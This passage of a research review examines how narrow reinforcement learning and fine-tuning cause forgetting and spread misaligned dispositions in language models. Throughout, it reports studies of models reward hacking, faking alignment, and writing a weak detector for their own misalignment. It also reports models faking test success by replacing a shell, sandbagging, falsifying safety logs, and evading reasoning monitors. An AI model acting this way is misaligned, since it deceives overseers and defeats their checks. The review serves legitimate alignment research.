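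Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence on the digit task, whichever method had trained the network. A simple curve relating the two explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The version of KL divergence that predicted forgetting best weights the difference by the original network's probabilities, so it is $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ in the notation used earlier. The distance the weights moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

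A correlation like this could arise even if KL divergence didn't itself affect forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset to test whether it does. For each picture, they calculated the fully correct labelling closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the solution it finds, and supervised training can find the same solution given the right data.

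The researchers also found that training steps causing a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more in the direction that worsens performance on the clothing, but they don't know why.

### Why the model's own outputs help

Suppose 60% of a model's correct solutions to an equation use factoring and 40% use a formula. Reinforcement learning samples these solutions and rewards both kinds, so at first the model keeps roughly the same mixture and only drops its wrong answers. Supervised training on solutions that all use a third method shifts the model toward that method. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the model closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. The proof needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model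 but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it trains the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, and found that the source of the answers was the important factor. One method trained the model only on its own correct answers and preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Another used both good and bad answers from other sources and caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

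Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on following instructions, general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The most striking result was for Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, where supervised training raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and the average score on other tasks by 0.5 points, so weaker learning can't explain the lack of forgetting.

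Two of the other tasks tested how well the models handled unsafe requests, so the result covers some dispositions as well as knowledge. Chen and colleagues also tested open-ended conversation. Before training, a judge preferred the Llama model's replies to GPT-4's in 41.6% of cases. After training on Countdown, the figure was 42.0% with reinforcement learning and 0.0% with supervised training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports a negligible loss of instruction following after reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

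Many reinforcement learning runs include a KL penalty. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that omits the usual advantage calculation learned less but also forgot little.

How much a model forgets also depends on when it wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues had each model generate answers before training, kept the correct ones, and used them for supervised training. The models still forgot a lot. When each model instead wrote a new set of answers at the start of every pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing.

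The failure of the first version is puzzling because Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the starting model's correct answers gives the fully successful distribution closest to that model. These data should therefore have been nearly ideal. The problem is probably that the models had at most five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so they could move towards those particular answers and away from the distribution the answers came from. The measured divergence supports this. For the smallest Llama model trained on general knowledge, it was 39.3 with the starting model's answers and 4.1 with reinforcement learning. Using data close to the original model is therefore not enough to keep the trained model close to it if training continues on the same data after the model has changed.

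Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of on-policy training with a simple example in which a model's outputs lie along a line, with one cluster for old behaviour and another for the new task. If the model can represent the two clusters separately, reinforcement learning moves the new cluster and leaves the old one unchanged, while supervised training takes probability from the old cluster to cover the new one. If the model can represent only one cluster, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised training does. Reinforcement learning also begins to forget when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

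*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model and finds that on-policy training can also fail when old behaviour has become rare, because a batch may contain no examples of it. For instance, if that behaviour makes up 0.1% of outputs, about 60% of batches of 512 outputs will contain none of it and can't directly protect it.

Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from smaller updates. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised training changes the parameters much more in every layer, and suggests that the pattern of forgetting might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. Researchers often choose very different learning rates for the two methods. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the rate is 50 times as high for supervised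 training. But Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates and still found a clear advantage for reinforcement learning, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a small KL divergence is not a guarantee

Measuring how far a model has moved on the trained task gives a developer only a rough indication of side effects. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in their own models. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after supervised training on its own general-knowledge answers, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after reinforcement learning on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9. KL divergence seems to be a better guide when comparing runs on one task than when comparing different tasks.

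There is also a mathematical limit. Let $p(x)$ be the share of training prompts that are $x$, and $D(x)$ the model's KL divergence on that prompt. The average divergence is

$$\bar D=\sum_x p(x)\,D(x).$$

No term is negative, so $D(x)$ can be at most $\bar D/p(x)$. If the average is 0.01, the divergence on a prompt that makes up 1% of the training set can be as high as 1. For a prompt that isn't in the training set, $p(x)$ is zero, so the average puts no limit on $D(x)$.

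Shared parameters can turn a small change on one prompt into a large change on another. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to each of two yes-or-no prompts, and both answers depend on the same parameter, but the second is ten times as sensitive to it. An update that raises the probability of "yes" to 55% on the first prompt raises it to 88% on the second. The KL divergence is about 0.005 on the first prompt and 0.33 on the second.

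As with the bad medical advice, a broad and a narrow lesson can look identical on the training task. A model that cheats only on coding tests writes the same programs there as one that cheats whenever it can. To favour the narrow lesson, a KL divergence penalty must therefore apply to prompts outside the task, not only to coding tests.

Even on the prompts used to measure it, KL divergence can be small despite a rare but serious change. If a harmful reply goes from 0.001% to 1% of outputs, a thousandfold increase, the divergence is only about 0.06.

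*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) offers a more optimistic theorem about reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It bounds the change in a model's safety by the covariance between safety and reward on each prompt. If the two are independent, safety doesn't change. The reasoning is easiest to see from the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

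$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. On a prompt where every reply gets the same reward, the exponential cancels out and the model should keep its old behaviour.

This solution treats every prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters. The theorem therefore covers rewards that directly favour unsafe answers but not hitchhiking in the narrow sense, which is the more important risk when a reward concerns only code.

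### Rewards that spread a disposition

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. rewarded correct answers to harmless tasks. Their experiments show that reinforcement learning preserves abilities well, but do not test what happens when the reward favours bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers in narrow subjects. It became broadly misaligned, as GPT-4o had after supervised training on bad advice. The harmful answers used in supervised training contain a lot of information about how a bad assistant talks, but a reward is just a number, so the model must have found much of the broader behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already represented something like general misalignment.

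During reinforcement learning, the effect was stronger in a model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful than in one that had also had safety training. OpenAI did not see this pattern in its supervised experiments. It suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, which makes sense because the model trains on its own outputs. If it rarely produces malicious outputs, the reward has few of them to reinforce.

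Rewards can also spread behaviour that is selfish rather than malicious. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Typically, both players get 3 points if they cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers rewarded a model for its own score against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect.

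They then gave it three other tests: a game in which one player decides how to divide money with another, a measure of how people weigh their own gains against someone else's, and a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. The first two tests involve payoffs, as the training task did, so the model might only have learned to maximise its own score in games. The questionnaire is less like the training task, so it is better evidence of a broad effect.

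### Reward hacking and what the model knew beforehand

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program might get the scoring system to record a pass by exiting before any tests run. Anthropic and Redwood Research studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The blogger thezvi describes the design in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to hack, either by training it further on synthetic documents or by putting hints in the prompt. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models.

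Other bad behaviour appeared at the point in training when the model learned to hack. The model cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts only partly fixed the misalignment. The model then behaved well in chats but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks, which a chat-only evaluation would have missed. Removing examples of hacking from the training data didn't help.

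Three remedies worked. The first was to close the loopholes so that hacking no longer earned a reward. When hacks worked only half the time, the misalignment was roughly half as large. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but most of the broader misalignment disappears. This fits Betley and colleagues' result for insecure code that the user had asked for.

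Later experiments with open models produced weaker effects. One group repeated the design with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, using programming problems with three hacks that always worked. The models often learned to hack, but broader misalignment varied a lot across models, tests and runs.

Another experiment in 2026 found almost no broad side effects. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active, on varied coding tasks that could be hacked, without telling the models about the hacks beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and even replaced the computer's command shell with a program that always reported success. The hacking did spread somewhat, since both models also tried to hack tasks that differed from those in training.

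But the hacking didn't spread to the models' general character. They scored close to zero on six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study. Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system in one of the tests, but it had also done so before the training. The researchers then tried to cause broader misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was terrible and they must never do it. The models soon ignored the instruction and kept hacking, but showed no sign of wider misbehaviour.

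Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code. The comparison shows that a model can be susceptible in one kind of training and not in another, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is safer, because the data differed as well as the training method.

| Experiment | What the model learned about hacks before reinforcement learning | Broader misalignment |
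|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Redwood Research | Synthetic documents or hints in the prompt | Strong, including sabotage |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Synthetic documents, hints in the prompt, or both | Inconsistent |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Nothing | Almost none |

One explanation for the pattern is that documents about reward hacking connect it with other bad behaviour. Training a model that has seen these documents could then strengthen a whole trait, whereas a model that discovers hacks by itself might learn only a set of useful tricks. The replication with Olmo and GPT-OSS models provides some support, because training on the documents raised misalignment in the 32B Olmo and the 120B GPT-OSS even before reinforcement learning began.

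Prior knowledge also affects whether the model produces any hacks for training to reward. Suppose a run samples 512 outputs at each of 200 steps, or about 100,000 in all. If the starting model hacks once in a million outputs, the run will probably contain no hacks. If documents raise the rate to one in a thousand, the run will contain about 100, which may be enough for training to reinforce hacking.

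However, the documents can't be necessary, because hints in the prompt also led to misalignment in the Anthropic study. The experiments differ in other ways too. The Kimi and GPT-OSS tasks allowed many different hacks, which may have encouraged the models to learn separate tricks. Almost all of the tasks involved software, and Kimi's training didn't go very smoothly. The obvious next experiment is to give the documents to one copy of Kimi but not to another, then train both on the same tasks.

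### Model size within reinforcement learning

The earliest evidence on the effect of model size comes from training chat assistants with human feedback, which is much less narrow than training on one coding task. The loss of other abilities in such training is called the *alignment tax*. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that it was severe in small models but disappeared or became a gain in large ones, which agrees with most of the evidence on forgetting from supervised training. Dispositions could still get worse. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that more training with human feedback made models express stronger political opinions and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

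More recent work provides little evidence on whether size affects forgetting in reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the size of their models only for supervised training. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost substantial old ability in reaching high accuracy on the chemistry questions. The larger models started with more ability, but the trade-off looked the same, contrary to most studies of supervised forgetting.

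Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for both methods. The table gives the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, across the three training tasks.

| Model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.5 | 0.0 |

The training method mattered far more than size. Reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting at any size that a trend would be hard to see. Supervised training didn't cause less forgetting in the larger models, even though Chen and colleagues trained them at one-twentieth of the smaller models' learning rate. This may be partly because larger models have more points to lose.

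Reinforcement learning can still harm other abilities when tested across a wider range of model sizes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. Larger models reached a lower loss on the trained task, but the base models showed limited or negative transfer to tasks outside mathematics. This summary groups the base models together, so it doesn't show whether the harm grew or shrank with size.

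The most useful comparison for misalignment is between the two Olmo models that learned about hacks from documents. Researchers ran each model twice and gave it six tests, including one in which it could frame a colleague. The last column shows the effective number of changed behaviours, calculated from the six misalignment rates with the earlier formula.

| Model and run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Effective number of tests |
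|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 2.5 |

The smaller model misbehaved about twice as often, but its misbehaviour was more concentrated in one test. This would fit the idea that side effects get smaller and broader as models grow, though two runs per model are far too few to establish it. The rates also include any misbehaviour from before the hacking. When the researchers trained a copy of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with the hacks disabled, it drifted towards misalignment too, so only the larger model showed a clear increase due to hacking.

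In other versions of the experiment, sometimes the larger model was more affected and sometimes the smaller one was. When the hints were only in the prompt, the most misaligned run of the larger Olmo model scored 6.4%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller. In the GPT-OSS family, after training that combined documents and hints, misalignment rose in the 20-billion-parameter model and fell in the 120-billion-parameter model.

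The size trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found in supervised training has no clear counterpart in reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 learned to hack without becoming broadly misaligned, even though it is larger than DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected open model in their study. This counts against the idea that size alone makes the side effects of narrow training broader. Size could still matter when the model already associates the rewarded behaviour with a bad character. To test that, researchers would need to give several sizes of one model the same documents, train them until they all hack equally often, and compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks.

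## What the trends imply for reinforcement learning on frontier models

Frontier developers use reinforcement learning to train their models on many kinds of tasks at once, probably for far more steps than most of the experiments described so far. No study seems to have measured hitchhiking in such runs at several model sizes, so any estimate of the risk has to combine evidence from smaller or less controlled settings. That evidence can support either a reassuring or a worrying conclusion.

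### The case for lower risk

Larger models seem to separate unrelated tasks better, so an update that improves a model's algebra should have less accidental effect on its medical advice. They also tend to forget less. Training on a model's own outputs preserved old abilities in both small and medium-sized models. A frontier run mixes many *environments* (tasks with their scoring rules), and their accidental side effects partly cancel. If hitchhiking were mostly accidental, it should be a smaller problem in frontier models than in small ones.

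A large run at OpenAI gives this case some support. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied saved copies of the reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They found no sign that the model had taken on a misaligned persona, and no misaligned behaviour on two tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study. Kimi K2.5, a very large model, learned to hack coding tasks and also showed almost no broader misalignment.

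Models may also be slow to discover flawed behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to teach models hacks with many variants of reinforcement learning. The models learned them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose one-fifth as fast as the reward.

The best reply is that most of this evidence concerns lost abilities or accidental overlap, which reveal little about whether a model becomes more likely to cheat. The o3 result is also less reassuring than it looks, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout that stage of training. The run therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model often earned rewards by cheating.

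### The case for higher risk

If larger models connect situations more by meaning, cheating on a software test could become linked to cheating in general. Even a weak link would matter if it persisted over very many updates, because its effects would add up. The rewards are also flawed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that unit tests check only a few cases and AI graders can be fooled. The problem is worse in harder domains, where tests are sparse and AI models increasingly write them. More capable models need harder tasks to keep learning, so their rewards may be less reliable.

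Grading errors don't automatically teach bad behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* models how the probability $p$ of a wrong solution changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-J\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\psi(p).$$

Here $\psi$ is a positive function, and $J$ is the rate at which the grader passes correct solutions minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If it passes 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7. At that value, wrong solutions still become rarer, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. They become more common only if $J$ is negative. Experiments on Python programming with artificial grading errors confirmed that the direction changes at $J=0$.

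But a particular trick can be an exception to the average. If it passes every time, it earns more than a correct solution that passes 90% of the time, and training can favour it even while most wrong solutions disappear. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation in which honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and hacks earn 1. If hacks start out rare enough, the simulated model first learns to solve the task honestly and switches to hacking only after much more training, so a developer who checked halfway through would see nothing wrong.

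A more capable model may have less to gain by cheating, though. If its honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the advantage of a hack that always earns 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.01, so training favours the hack far more weakly. This argument is strong for a fixed set of tasks, but weaker if developers keep replacing solved tasks with harder ones, on which honest attempts often fail. Developers can also find and close loopholes. Research hasn't established that related behaviours overlap more in larger models, and the evidence that emergent misalignment grows with size comes mainly from supervised training, with the clearest effects in models above 200 billion parameters.

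### Which side effects cancel

The two cases agree more than they seem to, because they mostly concern different side effects. Suppose that a run of $T$ steps divides its time equally between $N$ environments, and that each step in a given environment changes some unrewarded behaviour by a fixed amount, positive or negative. Let $\mu$ be the average of these amounts over all possible environments of this kind, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The total change is then typically about

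$$T\mu\;\pm\;\frac{T\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The first term is the part the environments have in common, and adding more environments doesn't reduce it. The second term is the accidental part, which shrinks as the environments become more varied. The table gives both parts for 100,000 steps with $\sigma=0.01$ and $\mu=0.001$, where one unit is the effect of one step on the behaviour it trains.

| Environments | Accidental part | Part from a shared flaw |
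|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

If one unit is again a rise of 0.001 in log-probability, 100 units make the behaviour about 10% more likely. Training twice as long on the same environments doubles every number in the table, including the accidental part, because each environment keeps pushing the same way as before. If the extra steps go to new environments instead, the shared part still doubles, but the accidental part grows more slowly.

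A flaw can have this effect without being in every environment. An overlap of 0.02 in 5% of the environments and zero in the rest averages to the same 0.001. For example, one in twenty coding environments might use a test program that records a pass if the model's code exits early. By contrast, if half of the graders reward long answers and the other half reward short ones equally strongly, their effects on length largely cancel.

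Developers often reuse graders and software between environments, so what looks like a thousand tasks may have only a few independent sources of error.

Mixing in alignment training can also stop the total change from growing indefinitely. Suppose the other training increases an unwanted behaviour by 0.001 units per step, and alignment examples remove 0.01% of the accumulated change at each step. The change levels off at 10 units, where the two effects are equal. Without the alignment examples, it would reach 100 units after 100,000 steps and 200 after 200,000.

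This correction works only where the alignment examples affect behaviour. If the examples are chats and affect long coding tasks only a tenth as strongly, the change on those tasks reaches about 63 units after 100,000 steps and is still rising. Ordinary safety training had roughly this effect on Anthropic's reward-hacking model, correcting its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Alignment training at the end of a run can in principle make the same correction, but by then more change has accumulated.

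### A toy model of reward-seeking

Every environment in reinforcement learning has a reward, so a habit of thinking about rewards could be useful in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when this habit, called *reward-seeking*, would spread. A model could also earn full reward without reward-seeking, by learning the right behaviour for each environment.

For a single environment, the toy model has three main variables:

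- $p$ is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking.
- $s_R$ is the average reward of attempts that involve it, called the reward-seeking skill.
- $s_L$ is the average reward of all other attempts, called the local skill.

The average reward is $p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$. Training changes $p$ through an underlying score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. If $\alpha$ is the learning speed of that score, following the gradient of the average reward gives

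$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\alpha\,p^2(1-p)^2\,(s_R-s_L).$$

Reward-seeking becomes more common while it earns more reward than the alternative, and its frequency stops changing when both earn the same. A rare habit grows very slowly because its growth rate includes the factor $p^2$, where $p$ is the habit's probability. At a probability of 0.1%, it grows about a hundredth as fast as at 1%.

Each skill also improves faster the more often the model uses it. Since reward-seeking starts out rare, the local skill gets most of the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if its initial advantage is large enough, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

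Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking over local skills, which are useful in only one environment. Suppose that when reward-seeking grows in one environment, it also grows in each of the others at a fraction $c$ of the strength, while local skills don't transfer. With $N$ similar environments, reward-seeking then grows $1+c(N-1)$ times as fast as it would with one, but local skills still need as much practice in each environment as before.

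For a habit with a small initial probability $p_0$, the growth equation implies that it takes over roughly when

$$\big(1+c(N-1)\big)\,K\geq\frac{1}{p_0},$$

where $K$ is $\alpha$ times the reward advantage, added up over the time until the local skill catches up. If $K=10$ and $c=0.1$, a habit that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,000 environments, and one that starts at 0.01% needs about 10,000. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relationship: the rarer the habit, the more environments it takes, along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. This also held qualitatively when the environments differed in similarity, difficulty and learning speed.

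The toy model shows how a model could end up with a reasoning habit it doesn't need. The habit helps at first, spreads, and stays after the local skills have caught up, because nothing then reduces it. If the habit never affects the reward, the equation predicts no change in it. Reward-seeking that spreads this way is hitchhiking in environments where it makes no difference but grows because of transfer from environments where it helps. It isn't hitchhiking in the environments where it helps, because it earns reward there.

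These conclusions depend on strong assumptions that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, that the effects of different environments add up, and that practising one skill doesn't improve the other. *Physics of RL* notes that if reward-seeking attempts could draw on local skills, the habit would spread more easily. One reader objected that the toy model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. This difficulty could favour reward-seeking if it worked well in every environment, but count against it if it depended on the local skills anyway. The toy model also assumes that all environments train in parallel until learning is complete, so adding environments adds training as well as variety. Testing the toy model would require experiments in which researchers set the initial habit and measure how much it transfers. Until then, it can suggest hypotheses about real runs but isn't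 evidence about them.

In Geodesic's toy model, by contrast, training can reinforce a habit that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a model solves a task cheerfully 30% of the time, solves it in a neutral tone 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both strategies have an advantage of 0.5, but each one's update is its advantage times its probability, so the cheerful strategy gets 0.15 and the neutral one 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 1.5 to about 1.58 in one step and keeps growing. Chance also matters, because in small batches the strategy that succeeds more often early on can become dominant.

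The two toy models disagree because they store habits differently. Geodesic gives each complete strategy its own parameter, whereas *Physics of RL* separates the habit from the skill, so on average training doesn't push a habit that has no effect on the reward. Real models share parameters in more complicated ways, and Geodesic cautions that its results may depend on how it assigns parameters.

Model size could affect every variable in the growth equation. A larger model has probably learned more about how developers train and grade models, which could make reward-seeking more likely at the start of training and more useful. But if a larger model also learns each task faster, its local skills will close the gap sooner. The toy model predicts that the risk rises with the variety of training, but it can't predict the effect of model size until someone measures how these variables change with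 size.

### Observations from large runs

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of a rewarded style that spread beyond its setting. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The report traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response as in other responses.

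The cause was the reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. This shared flaw doesn't cancel out, because the reward favoured the same words across most datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Equal proportional increases mean roughly equal changes in log-probability, so the side effect per unit of gain was close to 1, which indicates almost complete overlap. There were still far fewer extra mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy setting, because they were rarer there to begin with.

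Later training may have spread the habit further. OpenAI had reused model outputs in supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The increase could come from training directly on such examples. Comparing a single model with and without the prompt gives better evidence of transfer, but it can't show whether size mattered.

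Developers would find it more worrying that o3 increasingly remarked, in alignment tests, that it might be in such a test. The share of answers with this remark rose from 2% to 20.6% during the capabilities training, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya. None of the training environments were alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model wasn't simply making such remarks everywhere.

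It also reasoned more about rewards, graders and monitoring in both kinds of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside the task's scenario. In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the total length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't explain the rise. More metagaming didn't always go with worse behaviour. In a test that asked the model to report its answers to a survey about power-seeking, the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started.

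This may not be hitchhiking in the strict sense, because thinking about hidden tests could directly help a model earn rewards on coding tasks. But such thinking also appeared in alignment tests, which played no part in the training, and that is still a side effect. All the copies of o3 came from one run and presumably had the same number of parameters, so the rise shows the effect of more training, not of a larger model.

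In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about graders also changed what o3 did. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders rewarded one style of code and that another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy used its graders' style 80% of the time and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points.

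This gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between authorities that didn't include a grader stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether the documents said graders rewarded honesty. The method passed a check in which training GPT-OSS-120B on reward hacking raised the grader gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to graders is therefore fairly strong, and it doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning.

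*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar result from a simpler test. The late checkpoint followed hints about what would earn a reward more often than the early one did, even when this meant disobeying its instructions. It sometimes did so even after the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning. The released version of o3 followed the hints less often, so later training had at least partly removed or hidden the tendency.

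That correction was uneven in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results for the released model. The table gives the share of answers with metagaming and the share with misaligned actions, both at the end of the capabilities stage and after all later training, including safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to finish an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | – |
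| Deliberately scoring low on a test | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

The model improved a lot on the last test, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether it had learned to be honest for its own sake or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The side effect therefore may not shrink with more alignment training, even when its visible signs disappear.

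The latest observation concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks.

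Astra also did better on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These results can't fully separate better behaviour from reduced visibility, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss some misbehaviour. But they do show that not everything got worse as OpenAI's models became more capable.

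OpenAI says that it changed both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning between Sol and Astra, and it hasn't disclosed the size of either model. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But several of the experts who told Fortune they were alarmed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

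*Monitoring Monitorability* lists larger models' lower reliance on written reasoning as only one of several reasons why monitoring might become harder. Length penalties could also make the reasoning terser, and training could accidentally put pressure on its content. OpenAI found that some of its reinforcement learning runs had accidentally graded the reasoning itself, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. Such grading would reward a change in the reasoning directly, so the change wouldn't be a side effect.

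OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the models whose chains of thought were accidentally graded during RL. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident raised. But OpenAI's investigation covered earlier models, so it can't explain why Astra became harder to monitor or show how much of the change came from its size.
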